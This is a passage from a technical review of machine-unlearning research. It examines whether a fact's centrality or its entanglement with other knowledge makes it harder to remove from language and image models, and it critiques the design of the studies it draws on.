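Shah and colleagues argue that WHP hides an answer but leaves the pathway to it intact, so well-connected facts remain easier to recall. GA+KL damages the pathway itself. A well-connected fact shares many weights with other facts in the forget set, and every step of gradient ascent on any of them changes those weights again, which exposes the well-connected fact to more damage.

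This argument depends on the neighbours also being targets. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the neighbouring contracts were supposed to stay, so efforts to preserve them would also have protected what they shared with the target. Both studies could therefore be right, because a fact may be easier to unlearn if its neighbours are being removed with it and harder if they are being kept. Neither study tested this by comparing removal of the same neighbours with keeping them.

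Qiu and colleagues also tried a version of GA+KL. Two of their three models reproduced more of the well-connected contract than of the other one, while the third, Mistral, reproduced less. Mistral with this method was also the only combination in which the well-connected contract had the better deviation. The method evidently doesn't always produce the reversal. Borisiuk and colleagues' result for their fine-tuned model is closer to Shah and colleagues' result, since gradient ascent removed more of its popular facts.

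The negative correlation may have a simpler explanation. Gradient ascent repeatedly penalises the model for correctly continuing text about Harry, Hermione and Hogwarts, so the names themselves may become cues for a bad answer. Prompts with more of these names would then produce worse answers, wherever the fact sits in the graph. This would also fit Shah and colleagues' finding that higher-scoring prompts led to more fabricated answers after GA+KL.

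One of their results conflicts with a negative relationship between score and factual answers after GA+KL. Prompts written as requests from an authority had the highest average score of the four kinds, so they should have produced the fewest factual answers. Instead, they produced more than the plain prompts in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 points. The negative correlations come from comparing prompts of the same kind, so they don't predict what happens when someone rephrases a question.

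### Does rewriting the prompt prove causation?

Shah and colleagues call the relationship causal because of an experiment in which they changed the score directly. For each subject, they had a language model rewrite 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts to raise or lower the score while keeping the meaning. The table shows the probability of a factual answer before and after rewriting.

| Rewriting | WHP | GA+KL |
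|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring prompts, score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High-scoring prompts, score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes went in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that wording affects how much an unlearned model reveals, but it isn't evidence about the centrality of stored facts, because each rewrite changed only the prompt. The weights and every fact's position in the graph stayed the same.

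The rewrites also changed the clues in the prompts. One prompt originally described Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends in a battle, and the rewrite added the names of the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. A model could give a more factual answer to the new version by repeating or extending those details. Another prompt originally named four students, the Room of Requirement and Lord Voldemort. Its rewrite, "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle," no longer identifies the scene or even the book. Shah and colleagues compared text embeddings to check that each pair had similar meanings, but two sentences can be similar in topic without containing the same clues.

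The scoring makes the problem worse. The judge models were asked what percentage of each response was "objectively verifiable", but they weren't given a correct answer to compare it with. A true statement about something else could therefore count as recall.

The starting values for GA+KL are also hard to reconcile with the main result. The correlations for GA+KL are negative, but before any rewriting, high-scoring prompts had a 0.37 chance of a factual answer and low-scoring prompts had a 0.13 chance. If the score determined recall, raising the scores of low-scoring prompts should also have made them behave like high-scoring ones. Under WHP it nearly did, bringing their chance of a factual answer to 0.69, against 0.74 for high-scoring prompts. Under GA+KL their chance fell from 0.13 to 0.04, even further from 0.37. Either the two selected groups are unusual or the rewriting changed something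 other than the score.

A better test would vary the fact's connections instead of the question. An experimenter could train two models on the same invented fact, repeated equally often, but include many related facts in one model's training data and few in the other's. After unlearning, both models would get the same prompts.

### Forecasting what will survive

Shah and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would still produce factual answers, using several graph scores, the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen factual response above a randomly chosen non-factual one. Their best predictive model achieved an AUC of 0.834 on prompts they had set aside, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

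Much of that success may have come from inputs other than centrality. A third of the 28,800 responses came from models before unlearning, which naturally recalled more, so information about whether unlearning had taken place could by itself make the forecast more accurate. The main score and its interactions with the unlearning method ranked highest among the inputs, but Shah and colleagues give no AUC for a forecast without them. Three other graph scores, correlated with the main one at 0.97 or 0.98, each had an AUC of only about 0.51 when used alone. This may be partly because the positive and negative relationships cancel out when the methods are pooled.

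Developers would find it more useful to forecast results for a subject nobody has tried to unlearn yet. Shah and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the Harry Potter prompts and got an AUC of 0.69 when they tested it on senators. Fitting it to senators and testing it on Harry Potter gave 0.65. The same kind of model had reached 0.799 on subjects it had already seen. A developer would also be ranking only responses from models that had already been through unlearning, which is harder than ranking a mix of responses from before and after.

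## Can difficulty be predicted from the model's internals?

Shah and colleagues based their forecasts on a graph of names that occur together in text, which may not match how a model stores information. Measurements taken inside the model might give better forecasts. They would also test more directly whether a concept's connections make it harder to remove, as long as they don't depend on the outcome of the removal.

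### Entangled forget and retain sets

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tried this on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category such as "truck". Before any unlearning, they took the activations for every training image just before the final layer and treated each image as a point. They then computed

entanglement score = [spread(F) + spread(R)] / ½[offset(F) + offset(R)]

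F is the forget set and R is the retain set. A set's spread is the average squared distance of its points from their own centre. Its offset is the squared distance from that centre to the centre of all the data. Suppose the two sets are equal in size and each has a spread of 1. If their centres are 2 apart, each offset is 1 and the score is 2/1 = 2. If their centres are 0.2 apart, each offset is 0.01 and the score is 2/0.01 = 200.

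Zhao and colleagues made forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, these averaged about 310, 1,080 and 1,610. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, using a "tug-of-war" score:

ToW = (1 − gap on F) × (1 − gap on R) × (1 − gap on test images)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models. A perfect match scores 1, and three gaps of 10 percentage points give 0.9³, or about 0.73. The score combines completeness and specificity, and it doesn't penalise harm that retraining would also have caused.

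Every unlearning method scored lower on highly entangled sets than on the least entangled ones. Methods that train the network to give forgotten images a wrong label did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the wrong label spreads to nearby images in the retain set. However, they varied entanglement by picking images at different distances from the overall centre, and those images may differ in other ways, such as how confidently the network classifies them.

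They also studied memorisation, which is essentially the self-influence that Triantafillou and colleagues describe, applied to images. Most methods came closer to the retrained model when the forget set contained barely memorised images, although the relabelling methods showed the opposite pattern. Most methods did better on these images because, if a network would classify an image correctly without having seen it, the original model already behaves like the retrained one and unlearning needs to change almost nothing. Several methods left accuracy on such images very high.

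These images are therefore easy to unlearn if the goal is to match a retrained model, but the network still recognises them. The same may be true of a central fact that a model could work out from its other knowledge. It would count as easy to unlearn by the tug-of-war score, even though a developer trying to remove it would have achieved very little.

### Comparing circuits

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding Unlearning Difficulty*, score individual items in a language model by the circuit behind each answer. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components, mainly its attention heads and MLP blocks, that matter most for a particular output. One can test how much a connection matters by replacing its signal with zero, or with the signal from a slightly different text, and measuring how much the output changes.

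Testing every connection this way would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues estimate each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its signal by a gradient. Because gradients are reliable only for small changes, they average the gradient over several steps between the original input and the altered one. They then represent the circuit as a list with a 1 for each connection it includes and a 0 for each one it leaves out.

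The next step is to find examples of easy and hard items. Cheng and colleagues run unlearning and search for a small group of items that the model predicts badly afterwards (easy) and another that it still predicts well (hard). They do this five times with different random seeds and keep the items that appear every time. The circuits for these items in the *original* model become the easy and hard "anchors". (The published formula for choosing hard items can't be exactly what they used, since choosing no items at all would minimise it.)

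Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty, or CUD, places any other item between the two anchors:

CUD = (1 − e) / [(1 − e) + (1 − h)]

Here e is the similarity of the item's circuit to the easy anchor, and h is its similarity to the hard one. If e is 0.9 and h is 0.7, the score is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, so the item should be fairly easy. An item with a similarity of 0.9 to both anchors scores 0.5, as does an item with a similarity of 0.1 to both, so a score near 0.5 may mean only that the item resembles neither anchor.

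Cheng and colleagues used the score to choose harder and easier forget sets from TOFU, the collection of invented authors. They applied four unlearning methods to each set, using the same settings. The table gives the averages. Efficacy is 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and those it should have forgotten.

| Forget set | Efficacy | Score on retain set | General knowledge |
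|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard by CUD | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Easy by CUD | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |

Hard sets reduced efficacy by 14.1 points on average, and easy sets raised it by 3.3. The retain score changed much less, so CUD seems to predict completeness better than specificity. But the hard sets did more damage relative to how much the model forgot. From pre-unlearning scores of 22.0 for efficacy and 79.3 for retain, the retain score fell by about 0.7 points for each point of efficacy gained with the hard sets, compared with 0.35 with the default sets and 0.3 with the easy ones.

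That calculation assumes that all three sets started from the same efficacy, but Cheng and colleagues give only one starting figure. If the model had already learned the hard items better, that could explain both the lower efficacy and the worse trade-off. In a second test, on film recommendations, the hard sets lowered efficacy by about 20 points and performance on retained data by about 16.

### How independent is the forecast?

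CUD, which Cheng and colleagues present as a way to estimate difficulty before unlearning, relies on anchors they identified by first running unlearning and seeing which items were hard to unlearn. The score ranks other items by their resemblance to the anchors, so it partly extrapolates from observed difficulty. Cheng and colleagues also don't mention excluding the anchors from the hard and easy sets. If any were included, their difficulty was already known.

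The score carries over between methods. Sets identified using anchors from one unlearning objective were also hard to unlearn with three other methods, and scores based on a different objective correlated at 0.76 with the original scores. It would be more convincing to find the anchors using one group of authors and then predict which facts about another group will be hard to unlearn.

CUD also has a weak negative correlation (−0.27) with a rival measure, Memory Removal Difficulty, under which an item counts as hard if small changes to the weights barely alter its probability. Items that were hard by one measure therefore tended slightly to be easy by the other. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the measures capture different things. They may be right, but they didn't test which measure better predicts the outcome that both are supposed to predict.

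Circuits for hard items relied more on connections late in the network, which gives some idea of what makes an item hard. A direct connection from the tenth MLP block to the output appeared in 36% of circuits for hard items and 20% of those for easy items, while a connection from the third block to the sixth appeared in 35% of circuits for hard items and 57% of those for easy items. These are differences of degree, since every connection that Cheng and colleagues list appeared in some circuits of both kinds.

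A pathway can be long or late without being central. The items that were easy to unlearn reused the same few connections more heavily, while the hard items drew on a wider range of rarely used ones. If centrality is measured by reuse, the items with more central circuits were easier to unlearn.

This fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that a fact's connections expose it to more damage when its neighbours are also targets, because every item in these counts belonged to a group chosen for forgetting. Cheng and colleagues did not count how often the items to keep use the same circuit connections, which would be necessary to learn whether shared circuits cause collateral damage.

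### Predicting whether an edit will work

For knowledge editing, *TangleScore* (2026) introduces a score for how strongly a piece of knowledge resists change. The score correlates strongly with how well an edit carries over to paraphrases and related prompts, which is one part of completeness. The editing method PIPE uses the score to set how strongly it removes the old knowledge and writes in the new. Across four models, PIPE beat earlier methods by 6.49% on carrying edits over to other prompts. This supports the score only indirectly, since PIPE is also a new editing procedure.

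Much simpler measurements also predict difficulty. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) finds that new answers are harder to install when the model gave them a lower probability before the edit. *DynEdit* (2026), which edits longer passages, finds that editing is harder at tokens where the original model was more uncertain. *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum* (2025) predicts difficulty from a fact's popularity, the model's familiarity with it and the form of the question.

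None of these involves connections between facts. A model is probably more confident about central facts, so a centrality score could predict editing difficulty only because it reflects the model's confidence. Anyone proposing such a score should show that it predicts difficulty better than confidence alone.

### Auditing collateral damage in advance

CUD and TangleScore mainly address whether the target will change. Su, Shah and Le (*PreUnlearn*, 2026) try to predict what else will be harmed. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three methods, and measured the rise in perplexity (how badly the model predicts a text) across all the topics.

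Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for every model and method. In a multiple-choice test after gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Accuracy therefore fell almost as much on unrelated topics as on related ones, and Llama still answered 52% of the questions about the forget set correctly, down from 61%.

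For each forget set and each set of other passages, Su and colleagues tried to predict

damage ratio = log(perplexity increase on other text) / log(perplexity increase on forget set)

where each increase is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means that the other text was unharmed, and a ratio of 1 means that it suffered as much as the target. Putting in the average increases for gradient ascent on Llama gives about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Dividing by the effect on the target keeps weak removals from looking specific.

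The forecasts used 80 properties of the texts, such as their length and how similar the passages were to one another. None of these came from inside the model being altered, because a separate small model turned the passages into vectors. *PreUnlearn* shows how much a developer can predict without looking inside the model, which is a useful baseline for internal measures. The best single predictor was the distance between the centres of the forget set and the other set, which is closely related to Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score. There was less damage when the centres were farther apart.

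Su and colleagues trained their forecasts on the results for some topics and tested them on others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage reached 0.93 for gradient ascent and was at least 0.51 for the hardest method to predict. But the published figures conflict. For a method called UNDIAL on Llama, the correlation is at least 0.86 in one analysis and 0.59 in another, apparently from the same test.

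The forecasts were also less dependable on a tenth topic, which Su and colleagues held back completely. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the forecasts explained between 26% and 75% of the variation in damage, depending on the statistical model. The model that predicted best here had been the worst of the three in the earlier tests, so a developer would probably have chosen a different one.

Relations between two sets of texts predicted damage better than properties of either set did. The comparison did not include centrality, because none of the properties of a forget set measured how close it was to everything else. It therefore can't show whether entanglement with particular knowledge matters more than centrality. Unlearning some topics caused wider damage than unlearning others, and Su and colleagues could test whether those topics were the most central by averaging each topic's distance from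 all the others.

For edits, the activation overlap that Baser and colleagues measured is closer to a forecast made purely from the model's internals. It uses the model's own activations and, unlike CUD and *PreUnlearn*, doesn't have to learn from earlier removals. It is also fast enough to compute for thousands of facts, because it needs only one pass through part of the model per fact and ran 2.74 times as fast as GradSim.

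### Do better-connected features cost more to ablate?

Another way to test the idea would be to rank a language model's features by number of connections, ablate them one at a time, and see whether removing the better-connected ones damages the model more. A literature search found no study that makes this comparison.

The closest work is on models of cell biology. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, 72 of the 4,065 features had more than 1,000 connections each. Kendiukhov suggests that the model may be vulnerable to disruption of these hubs, but does not compare a hub's rank with the performance lost when it is disrupted. The connections were identified through ablations, so the ranking already measures what ablation does inside the model. A fair test would need a separate outcome, such as accuracy on a task. Eight of the top 20 hubs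 also matched no known biological process, so a hub may not correspond to anything a developer would want to remove.

The effect of ablating a hub also depends on the direction of its connections. Ablating an early hub disturbs whatever comes after it. But *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* also found late features that receive input from about 90 of the 120 features traced. Few features may depend on a late hub like this, despite its many connections.

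Even a good ranking might not predict the effect of ablation, because several features can carry the same information. In the cell model, ablating three related features together had only 59% of the sum of their separate effects. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found similar redundancy in GPT-2, on a task where the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Ablating a feature for one name weakened the model's preference for that name, but with 15 such features ablated at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

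Redundancy may also depend on the kind of knowledge. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 spreads the relation between a thing and its broader category, as in "a dog is an animal", over many features, which makes it robust to disruption. The reverse relation, from a category to its members, relies on fewer features and is more vulnerable. If central concepts are stored redundantly, ablating one feature would do little harm but would also remove little of the concept. Seeing little harm from ablating one feature could then be a sign that clean removal will be hard.

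Some researchers have built feature graphs for language models, but not to predict how cleanly a concept can be removed. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links features that tend to be active together, then ablates or amplifies whole groups of them. To reduce noise, it leaves out features that are active more than 1% of the time, which may include the most central ones.

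Being active together is also weak evidence of what an ablation will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that observing a model's ordinary activations is not, in general, enough to determine how it will respond to an intervention. Two models can give the same outputs for every activation observed and still respond differently when an intervention moves the activations to new values. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

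Among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression on the feature's activation. A count of connections based on gradients would therefore have a better chance of predicting how much damage an ablation does than a count based on which features are active together.

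The ranking may also depend on the sparse autoencoder that supplies the features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares graphs of the same language model from autoencoders that differ only in their random training seed. Matching each feature in one autoencoder with a combination of features in the other recovered 57% of the graph, by a measure based on connection strength. Matching each feature with only one other recovered 22%. A feature that is a hub in one autoencoder's graph may therefore have no single counterpart in another autoencoder.

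## Does entanglement cause the collateral damage?

Overlap can predict collateral damage without causing it. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning changed a model's answers most on the retained questions whose activations were closest to those of the forget set. But those questions probably also resembled the forget set in topic, wording and form, and any of these similarities could have caused the damage.

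We have a theoretical reason to suspect that the overlap itself causes the damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses linear regression, in which a prediction is the dot product of the weights with an example's features. Gradient ascent on an example x moves the weights along x, so the prediction for another example z changes in proportion to x·z. The damage, measured against a retrained model, is therefore concentrated on examples whose features point in similar directions to those of the forgotten one. Language models are far from linear, so this result only suggests what to look for in them.

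Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier studies of entanglement varied either the data or the unlearning algorithm but kept the model fixed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, compared sets of images that may have differed in more than their entanglement. Similarly, an algorithm designed to avoid overlap may do better for some other reason. A more direct test would vary only the model.

### Six models that differ in entanglement

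In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues published the first controlled experiment of this kind. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. They treated medicine, chemistry and the environment as "adjacent" topics, and everything else as the retain set.

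To control entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed from the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. Here it was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. What happens next depends on the article:

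- For a biology article, the whole model predicts the text and computes gradients as usual. The developer then sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns from the article.
- For a random 10% of other articles, the developer switches the reserved part off while the model predicts the text. The rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- For the remaining 90%, training is normal and updates all the weights.

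Shilov and colleagues designed the method to remove knowledge. After training, they switch off the reserved part, which removes most of the model's biology knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues left that part on because they wanted a side effect of the method, which moves the model's activations for biology away from its activations for other topics. They used masking for only the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training steps, with ordinary training before that.

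They kept the masked steps together because scattering even a few of them through training would have separated biology strongly. Once the reserved part begins to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic also mostly updates that part, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with the reserved part assigned to Spanish and 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After they switched off the reserved part, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

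Wybitul and colleagues checked the separation with three measures, all computed from the last layer's activations. Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score compares the spread of two sets of points with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two sets after a nonlinear transformation, so it can detect differences in shape as well as position. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto 512 random lines and calculates how far the points of one set must move along each line to match the other.

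All three showed biology moving away from the other topics as the share of masked steps grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into a more entangled group and a more separated one. Although masking treated the adjacent topics and the retain set alike, the adjacent topics also moved away from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, since articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

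### Removing biology from each model

They then tried to remove biology from every model with three algorithms, none of which received any information about the reserved part.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes the biology text less likely while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. It gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. At the setting used, a token with a probability of 90% counts about twice as much as one with a probability of 0.1%.

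Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) doesn't use biology text at all. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values:

loss = (prediction error on the retain set) − λ × (distance from the original weights)

λ sets the strength of the removal. Knowledge that helps with the retain set survives because training keeps restoring it, but training does not restore biology knowledge in this way.

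Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers a middle layer's activations on biology text towards random directions and keeps its activations on retained text near their original values.

Wybitul and colleagues ran each algorithm five times at each of four to six settings and plotted the damage to retained text against the amount of forgetting. They measured both relative to each model's starting point. They stopped each run soon after the model's error on biology passed that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further rise would reflect general damage.

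The table compares the models after their prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average. It shows how much more damage there was to the model with no masking than to the most separated models.

| Algorithm | Damage to retained text | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
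| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Slightly more, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The adjacent topics were a harder test because none of the algorithms trained on adjacent text, so nothing protected those topics. Under WGA, separation helped as much on the adjacent topics as on the retain set.

### How strong is this evidence?

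The WGA result is the most convincing. The trade-off curves fell into the same two groups as the measures of separation, with the gap again between 40% and 60% masking. An unrelated effect of masking could explain the reduced damage only if it also changed sharply in the same range.

The evidence from WDR is weak, perhaps because WDR changes all the weights instead of targeting biology. Its damage to other topics may therefore depend less on what they share with biology.

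Under RMU, the fourfold difference is between two very small amounts, because RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained text as WDR. The entangled model with 20% masking was an exception and did about as well as the separated models. RMU rewrites weights in layers 5 to 7 of a 16-layer model, so separation in the last layer may be the wrong thing to measure for this algorithm. The exception could also be chance. Wybitul and colleagues trained only one model at each level of masking, and repeating the unlearning five times doesn't show how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

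Masking may also make biology more localised by concentrating it in a small part of the weights. WGA might do less damage to a separated model simply because its gradients fall mostly on that part.

The experiment covers one topic in small models and tests entanglement rather than centrality, so it can't show whether a central concept like "cell" is harder to remove than a peripheral one like the name of a beetle. All six models trained on the same articles, so biology had the same connections to other topics in their training data, yet the damage from removing it varied fourfold. This is evidence that links between facts aren't enough to predict the damage.

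### Does it matter where the knowledge is stored?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, directly tested whether unlearning works better when it targets the parameters that store the knowledge. They first trained all of a model's weights on 90% of the questions about TOFU's invented authors. They then chose a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream and trained only those vectors on the remaining questions, so they knew where the model had stored the answers to be forgotten. They ran unlearning either on those vectors or on a random set of the same size elsewhere.

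The right location gave no reliable advantage. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On their measure of the overall trade-off between forgetting and retention, the right location did slightly better than the wrong one in four of the eight comparisons and slightly worse in the other four. No difference was close to statistically significant. With five runs of each, they could have missed a small advantage but probably not a large one.

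Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of localisation in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using separate weights for the people to forget and the people to keep. They then scored how well each unlearning method's changes targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the correct weights to change scored 0.915. It produced about as much forgetting as SimNPO and did less harm to the model's general abilities.

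This is weaker evidence about location than it looks, because Boglioni and colleagues compared different algorithms, whereas Lee and colleagues ran the same algorithm in the right and wrong places. The designs also differ in that the vectors Lee and colleagues chose had already been trained on the answers to keep, while in *LACUNA* the details to keep were in other weights. Knowing where a fact is stored may help only if the same weights hold little that is worth keeping, which would make localisation useful mainly when entanglement is low.

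*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the function of the edited components matters too. It distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer, and proposes editing the lookup layers, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact the model has already looked up.

None of these experiments compares a model that stores knowledge in one place with a model that spreads the same knowledge out, so they can't rule out that localisation partly explains why Wybitul and colleagues' separated models were damaged less.

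### The same facts in different sentences

A developer can also change a model's entanglement by rewriting its training text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, did this with two sets of facts about invented people. They fine-tuned several models on the same facts but varied how the text presented them, then tried to remove some of the facts. Their score is based on the area under a curve of retention against forgetting. A score of 0.5 means the model lost the facts it was meant to keep as quickly as the facts it was meant to forget.

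When each training text contained a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the scores fell to about 0.5 in almost every case, so unlearning was hardly selective. Removal became substantially more selective when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph, or when the paragraph contained only facts to forget.

Facts were also harder to remove if the training text had stated them in three ways instead of one, but removal did less damage if the facts being kept had three phrasings. Unlearning worked better overall when all the facts had three phrasings. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that varied wording leads a model to organise its knowledge more systematically.

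Every version contained the same facts and the same logical links between them, so a graph of the facts would have given the same centrality scores. The versions differed in which facts the model learned together. A central concept presumably appears in sentences with many others, which may be one way that centrality in text leads to entanglement in a model. But Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri did not measure overlap inside their models, and they taught the facts by fine-tuning, not in the original training.

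### Horses, donkeys and mares

The image-generator study *You Can't Have It Both Ways* argues that overlap sets a limit no removal method can beat. It defines κ as the share of a target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. To estimate κ for "horse", the researchers counted horse activations close to an activation for a neighbouring concept. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, κ was 0.27 for "castle", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.89 for "dog".

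Their theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, γ is the average shift in the activations for other concepts, and L limits how sharply the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. Thorough removal means a small ε, so the minimum damage grows in proportion to κ. The argument is that thorough removal must move every activation in the target's region, including those in the part it shares.

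The theorem's bound holds only with a further assumption that connects κ and γ, because κ is a share of the target's region, while γ is an average over all the other concepts. If horses overlap with three concepts out of a thousand, removing horses could leave the other 997 untouched, and the average shift could be tiny.

The experiments show a trade-off between removing a target and preserving its neighbours. None of the thirteen methods, averaged over five targets, removed the target more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of the model's ability to draw the target's neighbours. STEREO removed the target in 99.8% of direct requests but kept only 18% of that ability. SEOT kept 85%, but about a quarter of the images still showed the target when a prompt only hinted at it. With STEREO, the model kept 32% of its ability to draw the neighbours of "castle" but less than 2% for those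 of "dog".

Much of that last contrast may come from how the study chose neighbours. Those for "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those for "horse" include "foal" and "mare". A model that can no longer draw dogs should also fail to draw a labrador, so counting that failure as collateral damage confuses specificity with completeness. A weaker ability to draw donkeys does count as collateral damage, but "mare" alone gives "horse" a κ of 0.78, nearly its full score, so that score mostly reflects the fact that mares are horses. The link with κ was also much weaker when the researchers added five more targets and averaged over four methods. The model kept 65% of its ability to draw the neighbours of the least entangled target and 59% for the most entangled.

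### Reducing the overlap

If entanglement causes damage, reducing it should make removal cleaner. A developer who knows before training what might need to be removed can use selective gradient masking for its original purpose. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two data filters, one that left out all the biology articles and one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same error on other topics, the model trained with masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. This is probably because other articles contain unlabelled biology, which a filter lets through but masking can largely absorb. Masking needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

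Once a model has been trained, the developer has to avoid the overlap during removal. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. The update makes "Paris" less likely partly by damaging what both sentences use, such as the meaning of "capital".

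CIR tries to remove these shared parts from the update. It finds the most common directions in the activations and gradients across the texts to be forgotten, on the assumption that common directions carry general information. It deletes them from both before calculating how to change the weights, so the update is more specific to each fact.

Sondej and Yang used CIR to remove hazardous facts about biology and cybersecurity from Llama 3.1 8B, and report 30 times less damage to general performance than with earlier methods. That ratio largely reflects their stopping rules, which allowed error on ordinary text to rise by 0.1% for CIR but 3% for the other methods. The comparison is fairer when every method is held to 0.1%. Under that limit, none of the other methods reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point. CIR reduced it far more, and most of that reduction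 survived an attempt to retrain the model.

Avoiding the overlap works only if enough of the target lies outside it. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no small change to the weights can achieve the required forgetting without worsening performance on the retain set. This condition is more likely to hold when the developer demands more forgetting.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports a similar limit. Its method resembles AlphaEdit, but instead of random Wikipedia facts, it protects harmless questions chosen to resemble the hazardous ones. The protected directions contain 95% of the squared length of the harmless questions' activations. In the layers Ronchetti altered, these directions took up only 8% of the dimensions, which seemed to leave plenty of room for removal.

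The gradient-ascent version of the method cut the share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all the matching harmless ones. (Ronchetti counted whether the model answered them, not whether it answered well.) But its score on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so most of the knowledge was still there. In Granite-4.2-3B, the same method lowered that score from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Granite's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

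## Does removed knowledge return, and does centrality affect its return?

A model that stops answering a question may have lost the knowledge behind the answer, or it may have kept the knowledge and learned not to express it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by training the model a little more and measuring how quickly the answer returns. If it returns after much less training than a model that never had the knowledge would need, the unlearned model must have kept something that helps produce the answer.

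Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's outputs alone aren't enough to tell whether knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two hardly differed and the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

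### Four outcomes of unlearning

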